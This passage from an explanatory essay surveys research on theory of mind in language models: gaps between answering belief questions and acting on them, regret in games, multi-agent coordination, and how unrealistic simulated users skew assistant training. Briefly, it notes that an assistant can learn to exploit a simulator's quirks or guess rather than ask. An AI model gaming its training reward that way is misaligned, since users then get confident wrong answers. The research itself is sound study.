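| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o probably judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. The robot in the first section made a similar mistake when it misread its owner's approval by ignoring what she could see. Reminding the model often helped. When Gu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its own answer about what the character knew, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. An assistant might therefore choose better questions if it first had to write down what its user knows.

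These models are now old, but the gap still appears in small open ones. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% for knowledge and 38.5% for predicting behaviour with the same model, so the scores also depend on how researchers run the test.

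How models recognise false beliefs may help explain the gap. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B and found components that detect when any representation, including an outdated photograph, differs from the current state of the world. A mechanism like this can detect that Mary is wrong about the can without predicting what she will do.

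Predicting what someone will do and choosing a good response can also come apart. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent loses by not responding in the best way:

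regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best possible strategy would have earned.

In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. Playing the best response to its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

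A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against the constant opponent, with a regret of 0.07, but correctly predicted that opponent's moves only 63.7% of the time. Against opponents that reacted to the model's moves, its regret was 0.91. Users also react to what an assistant does, so good play against the constant opponent is weak evidence of how a model would handle a conversation.

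In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on 300 tasks in a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could often send only a few messages. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so that failures would reflect poor coordination of knowledge.

No model completed any task in the hard half in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3% of single attempts and Gemini-Pro in 6.7%. The models still averaged 45.0% on questions about what other agents knew. In 93% of the failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, the agents had mishandled what others knew or needed, such as by withholding information or sending messages to the wrong agent.

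The hard tasks exaggerate the gap, because the researchers generated them mostly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2% of attempts but passed the belief questions only 27.5% of the time. Stronger models have also appeared since. It is safer to conclude that a designer can't predict from a model's score on belief questions how well it will act on those beliefs.

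### Whether simulated users behave like people

A learner trained with simulated users learns to anticipate the simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people deal with an automated customer service agent in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely showed frustration. They made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The people were playing customers from written instructions, so they may have been more patient than customers with real problems.

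The errors also vary with the simulator and the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. They compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

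An assistant trained with overly patient simulated users can learn to guess when it should ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking carries a penalty of 0.05 and a guess is wrong 30% of the time. If simulated users always correct a wrong guess, at a penalty of 0.1, the average penalty for guessing is only 0.03, so the assistant learns to guess. If half of real users give up after a wrong guess instead, at a penalty of 1, the average penalty for guessing is about 0.17, and asking would be better.

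In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different user simulators to measure how much the simulator matters. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on what people had written in real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how language-model judges scored the resulting assistants out of 100.

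| Simulated user in the test | Assistant trained with role-playing users | Assistant trained with users fitted to real data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted to real data | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Both assistants did well with the role-playing user, so a test that used only that simulator would have missed the difference between them. In a writing study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with role-playing users over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with fitted users over the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Giving the role-playing users varied personalities helped, but using a larger model to play them did not, although a larger fitted simulator produced a better assistant.

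Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should simulate that person using its own reasoning. A role-playing simulator does roughly this, so its simulated users write like a language model.

The study by Suh and colleagues casts some doubt on how far CollabLLM's results generalise, because CollabLLM also learned from a role-playing user, yet people liked it better. The two projects used different base models and rewards. CollabLLM's reward included task success and a length penalty, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' ratings of the conversation. A reward tied to the finished work may be harder to earn by exploiting one simulator's quirks.

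A simulator fitted to real conversations isn't necessarily realistic in other settings. Zhou and colleagues also tested UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator built in much the same way as the fitted one, and it scored only 62.0 on their index. It was trained on general conversations with chatbots, while their tasks involved customer service. A designer therefore needs data from people doing the same task the simulator will be used for and, as with robots, may need new data whenever the assistant changes.

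### Testing whether a system anticipates its user

A designer can test whether a system anticipates its user by keeping the task fixed, changing something about the user, and checking whether the system's questions change appropriately. Suppose a programmer and a beginner want the same function for splitting a file into words. Their earlier messages show how experienced they are, though neither mentions it directly. The table gives invented figures for how often each question leads to the right function.

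| Question | Programmer | Beginner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Should I remove stop words?" | 95% | 50% |
| "What will you use the words for?" | 75% | 80% |

A system that asks both users the first question succeeds 72.5% of the time, and one that asks both the second succeeds 77.5% of the time. A system that asks the programmer the first question and the beginner the second succeeds 87.5% of the time. A system that does the reverse also varies its questions by user, but succeeds only 62.5% of the time. The designer therefore has to try each question with both users to find out whether the system's choices suit them.

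The same method works for habits. Suppose one user criticises drafts freely and another says "looks good" to everything. Asking the second user whether a draft is all right will reveal little, so the system should instead ask her to choose between two versions. As a control, the designer can change the user's name or dialect while keeping her knowledge and habits the same. The system should then still seek the same information.

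A designer can test a system for second-order theory of mind by changing what the user believes about the system and nothing else. For example, one user might think it remembers last week's conversation, while another knows it doesn't. The system should tell the first user that it has no record of the conversation before asking for the details again, but it can ask the second user without explaining.

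At least some of these tests should include real people, since a simulated beginner may understand the technical question when a real one would not. The designer should also repeat each test, because a system may choose the right question once by luck. The system can record what it expects the user to say before each reply arrives. Wrong predictions mean that it needs better evidence about its users. If the predictions are accurate but the questions still don't suit the user, the system needs to get better at using what it predicts.
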